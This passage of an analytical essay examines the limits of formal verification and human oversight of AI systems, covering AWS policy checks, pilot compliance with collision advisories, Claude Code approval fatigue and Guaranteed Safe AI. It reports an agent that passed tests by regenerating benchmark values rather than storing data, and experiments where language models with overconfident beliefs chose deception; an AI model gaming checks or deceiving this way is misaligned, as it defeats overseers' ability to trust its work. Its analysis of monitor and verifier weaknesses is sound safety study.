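The choice of variable causes a further problem. AWS recommends defining tenureMonths as the number of complete months, so its value is 12 both for an employee with exactly one year of service and for one with a year and three weeks. Only the second has worked long enough for leave under the company's policy, but no rule based on tenureMonths alone can distinguish them. The rule with ≥ wrongly approves leave for the first employee, and the rule with > fails to approve it for the second. A reviewer who only compares "more than" with ">" would miss this problem.

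### What the 99% counts

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that the service should not approve. They made most of the added answers by removing a condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory conditions. They ran each of the 563 examples three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using translated policies that nobody had reviewed.

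Their main measure is what they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions.

This differs from the soundness of a verifier, which allows no wrong approvals. The table compares three settings of the service with a single language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking) that judged the answers directly. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
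|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 | 7.8% |
| Two of three translations agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 14 | 6.8% |
| All three agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 | 5.6% |
| Language model as judge | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 | 7.3% |

Requiring all three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also nearly halved approvals, from 344 to 179. Most of the gain in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. A system that never approves anything has a soundness of 100%, and one that approved 179 answers at random would reach about 96.5%.

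Of the formal check's 179 "valid" verdicts, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. When the language model judged alone, about 1 in 14 of its approvals was wrong, but it approved more than three times as many correct answers. With so few errors, and with each example run three times, the test can't show that the formal check's approvals were really more reliable.

An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers' chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, and those customers want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval. This is a sensible measure for operators, and the researchers also report the low approval rate, but the result depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 95% of its answers were correct and the other rates stayed the same, 10,000 answers would produce about 1,420 correct approvals and 9 wrong ones, so about 1 approval in 160 would be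 wrong. Those other rates may change, because the researchers altered the test answers mechanically and real chatbots may make different mistakes.

Human review seems to help a lot. When an airline's refund policy was translated into formal rules without review, 2 of the 13 approvals were wrong. After people spent several hours working on the rules, none of the 20 approvals were wrong, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. But the test had only 62 cases, and about two thirds of them weren't held out from the review. Only 18 of the answers should have failed, so finding no wrong approvals among them is compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of up to about 15%.

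*Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits AWS's headline figure of 99% to "unambiguous translations". In An and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The 99% is best read as a test result for the whole chain of translations on particular documents, like the conformance rates of the perception contracts for landing aircraft. The verdict can fairly be called a proof only of a conditional claim, that if the rules mean what the policy means, and the premises and conclusion mean what the question and answer mean, then the answer follows from the policy.

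### Wrong translations that look right

A solver's verdict is poor evidence that the translation behind it was faithful. If a problem requires x > 5 and the translation has x < 5, the solver reports in both cases that a solution exists. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied 950 translations that language models had made of 197 problems. Each problem had a reference translation, so the researchers could use a solver to check whether a candidate and the reference implied each other. In 260 cases they didn't, although the solver's verdict on both was the same. (The set leaves out translations that failed to run, so this is not an error rate for ordinary use.)

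They then compared ways to detect the unfaithful translations without the reference. A score of 1 means a method always ranks a faithful translation above an unfaithful one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The solver's verdict scores 0.5 by construction. Translating the formula back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original scored only 0.578, on a smaller set. A vote among five translations scored 0.863, so agreement is useful but not conclusive evidence. The best method, at 0.961, was a language model that the researchers had trained for this purpose with the solver's equivalence checks. Its score is still an estimate, because the model is a learned component.

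Concrete examples can expose errors that are hard to see in a formula. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) proposes generating one example that should satisfy a rule and one that should violate it, then checking both with the solver. In one demonstration, the text applied a requirement to every item, but the formula applied it to at least one. The example meant to violate the rule exposed the mistake. For the leave policy, only an example employee with exactly 12 months would reveal the error, not one with 11 or 13. AWS's service can use a solver to generate test cases from the rules and could produce this one, but someone would still have to notice that it contradicts the document.

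All these methods assume that the text being translated has a definite meaning. The airline's policy offered a refund for a delay of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether a passenger who travelled anyway could claim it. No translator can get this right, because the policy doesn't specify it.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the requirement gap as the difference between written requirements and what people want. In one of its cases, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The agent made the program six times as fast by having it regenerate the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them, and the program passed every correctness test. Nobody had written down that the program must store what its users give it, so a proof against the written specification would have succeeded, as with IronFleet's missing requirement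 about repeated requests. Language models can also add requirements that nobody asked for, such as deleting entries after thirty days. Krentsel and colleagues argue that a proof can't close the requirement gap, partly because people find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the general rule.

### What a change of representation has to preserve

Every translation must preserve whatever the later steps depend on. Zheng and colleagues make this point about autonomous vehicles and drones, where software turns camera images into symbols before reasoning about them. An error in that step can produce a well-formed input that makes all later reasoning worthless. They want engineers to state what each translation must preserve, and then to check this separately.

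For a leave policy, the list would include at least these items:

- Units: "2 years" has to become 24 months, and AWS warns that a vague variable description can produce 2 instead.
- Boundaries and rounding, as in the case of the employee with exactly one year.
- Exceptions in other parts of the document. The airline's policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and only later exempts those who were denied boarding.
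- Everything relevant in the question. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may pass as valid if the policy has no variable for fake notes.

The service lists the parts of a text that it couldn't translate, but an application has to read that list. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks report findings but don't block answers. They also don't verify the facts stated in the text. If an employee with six months of service claims to have eighteen, the solver correctly proves that someone with eighteen months is eligible.

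When both sides of a translation are formal, a machine can prove the translation correct. Zheng and colleagues point to translation validation, which checks each output of a compiler against its source. An English policy has no formal meaning to check against, so engineers can only make the unproved step smaller. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) translates requirements into an intermediate form and then into temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time. The second step preserves the structure by construction, so only the first relies on a learned component.

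AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* advises customers with complicated documents to have a language model rewrite them as clear if-then rules before uploading them. This may well improve the result, but it adds another translation by a learned model, and AWS rightly tells customers to compare the rewritten text with the original.

### The case for explicit rules

Defenders of these systems can accept all of this and still argue that a visible mistake is better than a hidden one. A language model that judges an answer directly also has to interpret the policy, but it does so afresh each time and leaves no rule that anyone can correct. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that checks contracts against a company's guidelines, legal experts can inspect and edit each rule without affecting unrelated ones. The system gave the same result in all ten runs for 97.0% of decisions. Part of the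 benefit comes from wording the rules more precisely, which raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% even when a language model still made the decision.

The solver can also find cases that a reader overlooks, because it checks every combination that the rules allow. An and colleagues describe a park where a senior citizen asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season ticket. The discounted price with tax is $35.75, so the chatbot answers no, and two Claude models from 2025 agreed. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of value. Using them reduces the senior discount, yet a visitor who buys 15 credits pays $35.34 in total. The solver returned a way to get in with credits as a counterexample. Newer models may also spot this option.

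Such feedback can also improve the answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision by a language model raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. But revising an answer until it passes also gives the model more chances to benefit from a mistranslation, much as an AI system can search for a flaw in a proof checker. An and colleagues' figures are fairly reassuring about this risk. Their benchmark has 14 questions that the documents don't answer, and after up to ten rounds of revision the service had approved an answer to only one of them, while the other methods had approved answers to between 9 and 14.

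Explicit rules are useful only if the people responsible for them can understand them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain cloud access policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The paper's tool has a language model simplify an exact description of the requests a policy allows, measures how much the simplification changes the description, and uses the exact version instead if the change is too large. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%.

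Repeatability also means that the faulty rule gives every employee with exactly one year of service the wrong answer, with a citation, whereas a language model judging each case separately might get some of them right. Once someone notices the error, changing one character in the rule corrects it for everyone.

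## Human operators as an assumption in the proof

A faulty rule stays in place until someone notices it. Many other guarantees rely on a person, such as a pilot who follows an advisory within seconds, a driver who takes the wheel when the software disengages, or a user who reads a command before approving it. A proof can include their behavior only as an assumption. In the braking example, the car travels 20 m for every second the driver takes to respond, so a proof that allows two seconds doesn't cover a driver who needs three.

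### How a proof describes a pilot

ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. The version of ACAS X for large passenger aircraft advises a pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, and the pilot has to carry this out. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved in which situations each advisory is safe, given a simple model of the pilot. For the first δ seconds after an advisory, the pilot may accelerate up or down within a set limit. From then on, one of two conditions has to hold at every moment:

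w·v ≥ w·v_target or w·a ≥ a_min.

Here v is the aircraft's vertical speed, a is its vertical acceleration, and w is +1 for an upward advisory and −1 for a downward one. The pilot has either reached the target speed or is accelerating towards it at a_min or more. For most advisories, the ACAS X designers assume that δ is 5 seconds and a_min is g/4, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the system strengthens an earlier advisory, they assume 3 seconds and g/3.

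The theorem is that the aircraft never come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other, provided the pilot fits this model, the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, and the system gives only advisories that are safe in the current situation.

Delay by the pilot greatly increases the time needed to separate the aircraft. Suppose both aircraft are at the same height and the pilot has to gain 100 ft by climbing at 1,500 ft/min. A pilot who reacts at once and accelerates upwards at g/4 needs 5.6 seconds. A pilot who first stays level for five seconds needs 10.6 seconds, and one who accelerates downwards at g/6 during those five seconds needs about 18 seconds.

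Jeannin and colleagues then checked a development version of ACAS X at 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. In some of them, the system's advisory failed their test for whether a later advisory could still prevent a near-collision, although a different advisory passed. They found between 32 million and 899 million such cases, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. (The test is cautious, so an advisory that fails it may still be safe.)

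Good advice can also become unsafe if the pilot follows it late. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that VerticalCAS, a simplified system that uses neural networks to give vertical advisories, is safe if the pilot responds immediately. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but it failed with a delay of three seconds. If the other aircraft is slightly higher, the network outputs "descend", but the pilot may still be following an older advisory to climb. The pilot's aircraft then passes above the other one, the network switches to "climb", and the pilot is late again. Julian and Kochenderfer could prove safety again after they barred the system from reversing its advice more than once.

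*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre within certain limits, even in the worst possible direction. From suitable starting positions, the pilot with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, but must still fly it.

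### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, the system that ACAS X is meant to replace, and it gave both crews correct advice. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, explains that the designers of TCAS had assumed crews would react immediately and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 ft/min within five seconds, without waiting for permission from air traffic control.

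Both aircraft were at 36,000 ft when the sequence began:

- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend because of crossing traffic.
- At 36 seconds, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed this out, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated the instruction to descend. TCAS had no link that would have shown the controller its advisories.
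- At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller was busy with a third aircraft and didn't hear them.
- The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft.

If the Tupolev's crew had responded as the later ACAS X proof assumes, their aircraft would by then have been about 740 ft above its original height, while the Boeing was 1,110 ft below that height. The 740 ft figure is for a Tupolev in level flight when the advisory came.

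Each crew did what its own procedures required. The Tupolev crew's flight manual described air traffic control as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing crew's manual clearly instructed them to follow TCAS. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) lists incomplete and contradictory regulations among the causes, as well as the tolerated practice of leaving one controller to work alone at night. The designers had assumed that pilots would obey TCAS, but nobody had made sure that every airline told them to.

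Even the crew that obeyed was slower than the designers assumed. According to the BFU, they switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the advisory and reached 1,500 ft/min 12 seconds later. Their recorded acceleration was only about 0.1 g. In Jeannin and colleagues' model, a pilot in level flight reaches this speed within about eight seconds, so the proof would not have covered this crew either.

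### How often pilots comply

Later data suggest that Überlingen was not an isolated lapse. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, analysed radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that over 12 months pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%, even though the analysis allowed pilots a generous margin.

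These figures are roughly a conformance rate for the pilot, far lower than the 92.4% that Li and colleagues measured for the vision software in their landing system. A proof that assumes compliance therefore doesn't apply to most of these encounters. This doesn't mean that TCAS fails two times out of three, because two aircraft may miss each other even if a pilot ignores the advisory. EUROCONTROL says the study is not well placed to determine how much safety suffers.

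### What the 737 MAX crews faced

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On two flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The first aircraft, flown by Lion Air, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

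The US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had assessed this risk. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing had based on the regulator's guidance:

- They readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls.
- This takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- They act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
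- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and has less strict safety requirements. Boeing had also tested pilots in a simulator, where engineers made the tail move as MCAS would but didn't simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor error that activated MCAS also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

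A correct response was possible, since a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash and landed safely. They worked through three checklists and switched off the electric controls for the tail. When they switched the controls on again, the problem returned, so they switched them off for good. The crew in Ethiopia apparently used the same switches, four months after the regulator had issued expanded instructions, but the nose-down force remained. The flight data suggest that the switches were on again shortly before the crash. According to the NTSB, the three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

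The report also cites a 2002 study by the regulator and the industry, which found that no method existed to estimate how likely people are to make mistakes with a particular design. Without such an estimate, a safety assessment can easily treat the correct response as certain. The NTSB recommended that the regulator develop methods to test assumptions about pilots, and require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that a fault can cause.

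With both TCAS and MCAS, the assumption that a person would respond correctly and in time failed. Many AI products now rely on the same assumption, though neither TCAS nor MCAS is a learned system, and neither came with a machine-checked proof like the one Jeannin and colleagues produced for ACAS X.

### Users who approve an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In principle, this guarantees that nothing dangerous runs without a person's approval. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

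According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer might approve just as many, and the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. A controlled experiment in the same article is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, which is itself a learned component, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

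The published counts also reveal how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the automated check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to notice these commands as any others, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to notice too.

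Anthropic sells the product that performed best. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on a live system may well be more careful. But the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for approval to offer much protection.

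Often nobody reviews the commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

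### Why people check less as systems improve

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. The tendency is partly reasonable. If reading a command properly takes 20 seconds and one command in 100 is dangerous, a careful user spends about 33 minutes reading for each dangerous command. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the user spends about 56 hours. Few people would keep that up, and they have even less reason to when the agent is more reliable.

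Safety calculations often treat the reviewer as a fixed filter. If e is the share of commands that are dangerous and m is the share of those that the reviewer misses, the share that do harm is

e × m.

Halving the rate of dangerous commands, e, halves the harm only if the reviewer's miss rate, m, stays the same. For example, a reviewer might miss 10% of dangerous commands before a new version of the agent produces half as many. If the reviewer then relaxes and misses 30%, the harm rises by half, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

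Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence that m changes. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. By then they had seen dozens of ordinary requests and no obvious threat. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue or growing trust may not explain the whole drop. The effect on safety is also small here, because the miss rate rises only from 83% to 95%, and an agent that made 15% fewer dangerous requests would compensate for that. A decline in the reviewer's performance matters most when the reviewer is good to begin with, which safety arguments often assume.

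Reliable systems also give people less practice. The NTSB cites research that emergencies are hard to manage partly because pilots rarely get to use the necessary skills. Frequent warnings can wear people out, so they aren't a simple remedy. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained their horizontal system to give advisories earlier and more often so that it would stay provably safe with less predictable turns. The proof then covered more kinds of flying, but more frequent advisories might make pilots less willing to follow them. The ACAS X designers face the same trade-off. They rejected Jeannin and colleagues' first safety conditions as too restrictive because they didn't want to disturb pilots unnecessarily.

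### Reviews that people do well

The same users who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they detect threats, but it does show that they read plans. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the purpose of the work in ordinary language, and arrive when the user is already deciding what to do.

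Better evidence comes from a study by Vatsa and colleagues that used a task with known right answers. Reviewers made far fewer mistakes on the hardest task when a tool described which requests a cloud access policy allows, so that they didn't have to work this out from the policy's code. Time probably helps too, since the formal version of the airline's refund policy gave better results after people had spent several hours on it.

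Aviation has moved in a similar direction. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of TCAS advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow the rest correctly. The NTSB recommended systems that show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts arrive together. It also repeated a principle that would have helped on the 737 MAX: engineers should design an aircraft so that any human error has limited consequences.

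Claude Code's new default follows part of this advice. The automated check handles routine commands, and the user has to approve commands again only after the check has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session. This mode prohibits some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user would approve them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible because the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. However, a person who sees very few requests may be out of practice when an important one arrives.

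An organisation that relies on reviewers can measure how often they miss errors by planting some, much as Fonseca and colleagues deliberately broke verified programs to test their specifications. This can be quite safe, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text of the request was false and approving it did no damage. A safety argument could then use a measured miss rate instead of an assumed one, although the organisation would have to repeat the test whenever the system became more reliable. Proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI depend on people who audit formal specifications, and the same method could test them.

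## Guaranteed Safe AI and the accuracy of the world model

Guaranteed Safe AI is probably the most ambitious attempt at an end-to-end guarantee, which covers everything a deployed AI system does rather than one of its parts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe it as a family of approaches that should work even for AI systems more intelligent than people. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because an attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers missed, or the system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

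The approach has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of a serious accident.
- The verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification in the world model, or calculates a bound on the probability that they don't.

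Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for running a power grid. The verifier lets the plan reach the grid only if it has a proof. Nobody has to understand the neural network that produced the plan, which helps because large networks are far beyond what verifiers can analyse. But the guarantee is conditional, like the stop-sign theorem. If the world model is right, the harm stays within the limit.

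The stop-sign model needs only a few quantities, such as position and speed. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification. Engineers can at least try to list these effects for a system that controls brakes, but it is hard to say where the list would end for a system that advises a government.

### Allowing for an imperfect model

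Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect a perfect world model, and they rank models from level 0, where all assumptions are implicit, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics is level 4. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

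A loose model can still be correct. It can give a set of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is, and the proof then has to work for all of them. If the set contains everything the real system can do, and perhaps some things it can't, the model is a conservative over-approximation. In the braking example, engineers could assume that the brakes slow the car at anything from 4 to 8 m/s², instead of exactly 5. The worst case is then

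10 + 20²/(2 · 4) = 60 m,

so the car has to brake 10 m earlier, and the proof covers wet roads as well as dry ones. It still doesn't cover ice.

As the set grows, fewer useful actions remain provably safe. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb 5 m ahead might step out at any moment. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within 5 m only if it is travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h) or less. Drivers go faster than this because pedestrians rarely step out without looking. A model that treats stepping out as unlikely allows normal driving, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

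Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the plan provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, the real system meets it with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step a second and ε at one in a million, the bound is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. A bound near zero guarantees nothing, but it doesn't predict a disaster, because many errors in a model do no harm. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, ε has to be about 3 in 100 billion, and showing this by observation alone would take some 3,000 years of operation without an error. Past data may not help much, since Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that powerful AI will create new situations.

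"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests limiting how long a system may run before it must be verified again. It also proposes a run-time monitor that checks whether observations fit the world model, and a trustworthy backup that takes over if they don't. The proof always depended on the world model, and the monitor tests that model, so some critics' objection that a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor seems too harsh. But the test can come too late. A car that assumes it can brake at 5 m/s² on a road that allows only 4 m/s² gets no sign of the error until it brakes, and by then it can't stop in time. A monitor also can't detect a change in something that no sensor measures.

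### Bodies, bridges and DNA

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model or measure the physical world well enough for such guarantees. One of Dickson's main examples is a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for an AI system that approves a DNA synthesis order only if it can verify that the risk of harm is below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state, and by 2024 researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

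In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues had partly conceded the point about initial states. They write that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that must be learned by observation.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied to Dickson with a narrower claim. A biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and synthesis machines would make only sequences with the board's digital signature. The proof would then concern cryptography and tamper-resistant electronics, and would not require simulating a human body.

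Nora Ammann, another co-author, defends a more ambitious check. A virus can't infect anyone without a protein that can get it into a human cell, so it is enough to model how its proteins interact with the cell's surface. The check would be conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies. It shows how an over-approximation can avoid an impossible simulation. However, it covers only one route to harm, and the specification in the original proposal also includes sequences that help to produce toxic chemicals.

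Dickson is right about the application as the paper describes it, and Omohundro's version is feasible because it guarantees less. It leaves the board to decide what is safe, and a proof about the machine wouldn't rule out someone later joining several permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence.

Omohundro's other example is bridges, which engineers design from models and which often stand for a century or more. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. So Dickson is too pessimistic in expecting guarantees only about rough approximations over short periods, at least for structures that people have designed to be predictable.

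Bridge rules also assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still find a weakness that the rules don't mention. Similarly, an AI system that searches for plans that pass the verifier may exploit a mistake in the world model, whether or not it intends harm. Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and wants formal models that would. For the formula above, this means that an error rate measured under ordinary use is weak evidence of how often the world model will fail when a system is searching for its errors.

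Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication combined with tamper-evident hardware. The stolen attestation keys in TEE.fail show that such evidence can be valid and still mislead the user.

### Moving the problem into the model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects more generally that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem. "You've just moved it around a bit", Hatfield-Dodds argues, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why, but supports formal verification as one method among several.

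Relying on a world model is worthwhile if the model is easier to check than the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A referee who knows the rules can check every move without understanding the player. Engineers already have good equations and plenty of measurements for power grids, so checking an AI system's plan against that knowledge may be much easier than checking the system itself. No comparable model exists for chatbots, and Ammann considers the approach a poor fit for them and for any problem that depends on what particular people will do.

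The paper's own examples range from one extreme to the other. (The last column is a judgement about them and not part of the paper.)

| Application | What the world model has to describe | Is the domain bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | Permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities | Yes |
| Managing a data centre | Customers, computing resources and secured hardware | Mostly |
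| Driving a car | Other road users, weather and people's preferences | Only in chosen scenarios |
| Diagnosing patients | The human body and outside causes of disease | No |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate's response to interventions | No |

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies meant to cover all of these. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage because critics can then attack a particular assumption, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

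Another argument for Guaranteed Safe AI is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to verify safety. This doesn't follow, because a planner needs only one route that works and can correct its course along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every route.

### An agent with the wrong beliefs

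Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study agents that learn from experience but can't form the right belief, whatever they observe. In one of their games, honesty earns 10 points. Deception earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if someone catches it. An agent that puts the chance of getting caught at p expects deception to earn

100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p,

which is more than 10 whenever p is below 0.45. An agent that can't believe in a risk above 0.1 expects at least 80 points, so it continues to deceive even if it gets caught every time.

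The researchers used instructions to give such beliefs to language models from six families. The overconfident versions almost always chose deception, even as the real risk approached 100%. Because the instructions supplied the beliefs, the experiment shows how models act on a wrong belief, but not how often they acquire one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that Guaranteed Safe AI has a serious flaw, because a policy can pass verification under the agent's mistaken model and be catastrophic in reality. This criticism is only partly right about Dalrymple and colleagues' design, in which the world model is separate from the agent's beliefs and people are supposed to audit it. A verifier using the correct risk would reject the deceptive policy. The criticism does apply if the world model and the agent's model share a mistake, for instance because both come from the same AI system or the same data.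 This could easily happen, since Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write much of the world model where people can't write it by hand.

Xu and colleagues also object that the verifier checks a fixed policy, although an agent may keep learning. They want a proof that every behaviour the agent could settle into is safe. But calculating those behaviours requires information about the real environment, so their stricter definition has the same difficulty.

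One of their results supports the conservative approach. Agents that believed the risk was at least 0.9 hardly ever deceived, even when the real risk was zero. They were as wrong about the risk as the overconfident agents, but they overestimated it, which is the safer error.

### Models of a changing world

Besides the requirement gap discussed earlier, Krentsel and colleagues describe a model gap, the difference between the environment a model assumes and the real one. A proof can show that a program meets its requirements in every situation the model allows. But certifying that the model omits nothing important would require a complete list of the conditions that matter, and that list would already be the perfect model. They conclude that people can narrow the gap but generally can't certify that it is closed in an open, changing world.

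A model that was once right can also become outdated. In one example, a program runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it with too little memory, even though the program and its proof haven't changed.

Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose a second loop around verification. People monitor the deployed system, limit the damage when it misbehaves, use the evidence to correct the requirements or the model, and then verify the program again. Much of this is compatible with Guaranteed Safe AI, which also includes monitoring and requires a bound on harm rather than certainty. The disagreement is over whether anyone can justify a number for that bound in an open system. The second loop doesn't supply one. It also relies partly on failures for evidence, which is acceptable for a web service that people can repair, but not for the irreversible catastrophes that Dalrymple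 and colleagues most want to prevent.

Their conclusion applies less strongly to a small system that people build and control. The makers of a network device can specify its processor, its software and the messages it accepts, and can require a new check after every update. They still can't rule out an unknown side channel, but they have far fewer assumptions to monitor.

### ARIA changes course

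The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

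The first applications were fairly limited in scope. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to develop safety guarantees for AI in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. In one Oxford project, AI agents would coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. The project's leader said the lack of rigorous safeguards was the main obstacle to industry adoption.

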